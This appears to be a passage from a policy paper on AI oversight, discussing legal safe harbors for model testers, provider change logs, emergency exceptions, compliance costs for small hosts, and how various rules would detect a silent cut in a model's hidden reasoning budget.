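Abraham and Bucknall propose a "safe harbor" that would legally protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the provider within a set time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar protection for testers who disclose problems responsibly, don't take or misuse sensitive information, and don't break other laws. They reject blanket immunity, so in a dispute testers would have to show that they had met the conditions.

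Developers could offer much of this protection without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers publish explicit permission to test, provide a channel for reporting problems and promise not to retaliate. Many software companies already do this for people who report security flaws.

Some of the proposed safe-harbor conditions could undermine testing for silent downgrades. If testers had to notify the provider beforehand, the provider could serve the full model until the test was over, so notice should come afterwards. A ban on commercial motives could exclude a business that wants to check the service it pays for. Testers may also need several ordinary-looking accounts, which a provider could ban under other rules. A safe harbor also wouldn't require providers to return the log-probabilities that the cheapest tests need.

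### Objections and possible answers

Few people would read a log of every change. Providers change their systems constantly, and a company that made 20 changes a week would log more than 1,000 a year. Even when Anthropic displayed notices inside Claude Code about the lower default effort, most users left the setting alone. A provider could publish the full log in a form that monitoring software can read, as two of the nine developers already do, and notify users directly only about changes likely to make answers worse.

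If a provider published detailed routing rules, competitors could learn how it keeps its costs down. The provider could instead give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish a short notice, such as "we have reduced reasoning at high effort by more than a quarter". Users would then have to trust the regulator to read the details and act on them. The trade-secret objection is weaker for numerical precision, since Together AI publishes it and still competes.

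Requiring a full evaluation before every change could delay urgent security fixes. If a new jailbreak is spreading, a provider may need to change a filter within hours. A component notice wouldn't delay the fix, because the provider could log it afterwards. A full evaluation could take much longer, so an emergency exception should let the provider make the change first and test it later. Providers might misuse the exception by describing a switch to a cheaper model as a security measure. To limit this, the exception should expire after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the provider has completed the tests.

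**Help for attackers.** If a provider disclosed that a weaker model answers requests every evening, attackers would know when to try. Providers could delay publishing such details until they had fixed the weakness, but then honest users would not know either. Secrecy gives only limited protection anyway, because an attacker can run the same cheap checks as an auditor and discover that something has changed, though not necessarily what.

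**Costs for small hosts.** Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that thresholds would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility. These costs would be hardest on small hosting companies. But automated refusal tests are cheap, though expert tests of dangerous abilities cost far more. Running 6,000 prompts through two versions of a model, with 500-token answers, would take 6 million output tokens. That would cost about $60 at GPT-6 Sol's September 2026 price, plus the cost of judging the answers.

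A size threshold could exempt small hosts from the expensive tests while still requiring them to publish their models' precision and file hashes. The threshold should depend on how many people a host serves, rather than on whether it trains models, which is the criterion in California's and New York's laws. Small hosts that run the same files with the same settings could also share the cost of one evaluation.

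### Who would notice a cut in hidden reasoning?

Suppose that on 1 March a provider cuts its model's average reasoning at "high" effort from 4,000 tokens to 2,000. It keeps the name of the setting and tells nobody. The table shows what each rule would add, assuming providers have 14 days to log a component change.

| Rule | Who would find out | What they would learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current EU Code | The AI Office, possibly | How the change affects the developer's risk assessment | Before 1 March if the developer considers the change serious, otherwise perhaps in the next six-monthly report |
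| Tested configuration | Readers of safety reports | The reasoning budget used in the tests | When the next report appears |
| Fixed snapshots | API customers, if the snapshot also fixes the budget | The change would apply only to a new snapshot | When the provider releases it |
| Outside monitoring | API customers and auditors who log token counts | Reasoning has roughly halved | Within days |
| Component trigger | Anyone who reads the log | The provider has cut the budget | By 15 March |
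| Drift trigger | Readers of the model's documentation | Answers have changed | After the provider's next test, if they changed enough |
| Capability trigger | The regulator, and the public if the provider publishes the results | How safe the model is with less reasoning | Weeks or months later, if the change crosses the threshold |

Outside monitors would probably detect the cut fastest. If the number of reasoning tokens per answer has a standard deviation of 3,000, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the cut with about 35 answers from before it and 35 from after. But they would need to have started logging before 1 March, and they would have to trust the provider's reported token counts. Chatbot subscribers usually don't get these counts, so they would depend mainly on the provider's log.

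The test questions would determine whether the cut set off the capability trigger. An ordinary refusal test might show little change, since even turning reasoning off usually left refusals unchanged in Ri and colleagues' experiments. A test like Fu and colleagues', which scatters harmful requests through long documents, could show a much larger change.

A provider could also weaken the component trigger by logging "reasoning now adapts to demand" once, then cutting the reasoning budget whenever it was short of chips without logging each cut. To prevent this, a rule could require the provider to run the same set of questions every week, at busy and quiet times, and publish the average number of reasoning tokens for each effort setting.
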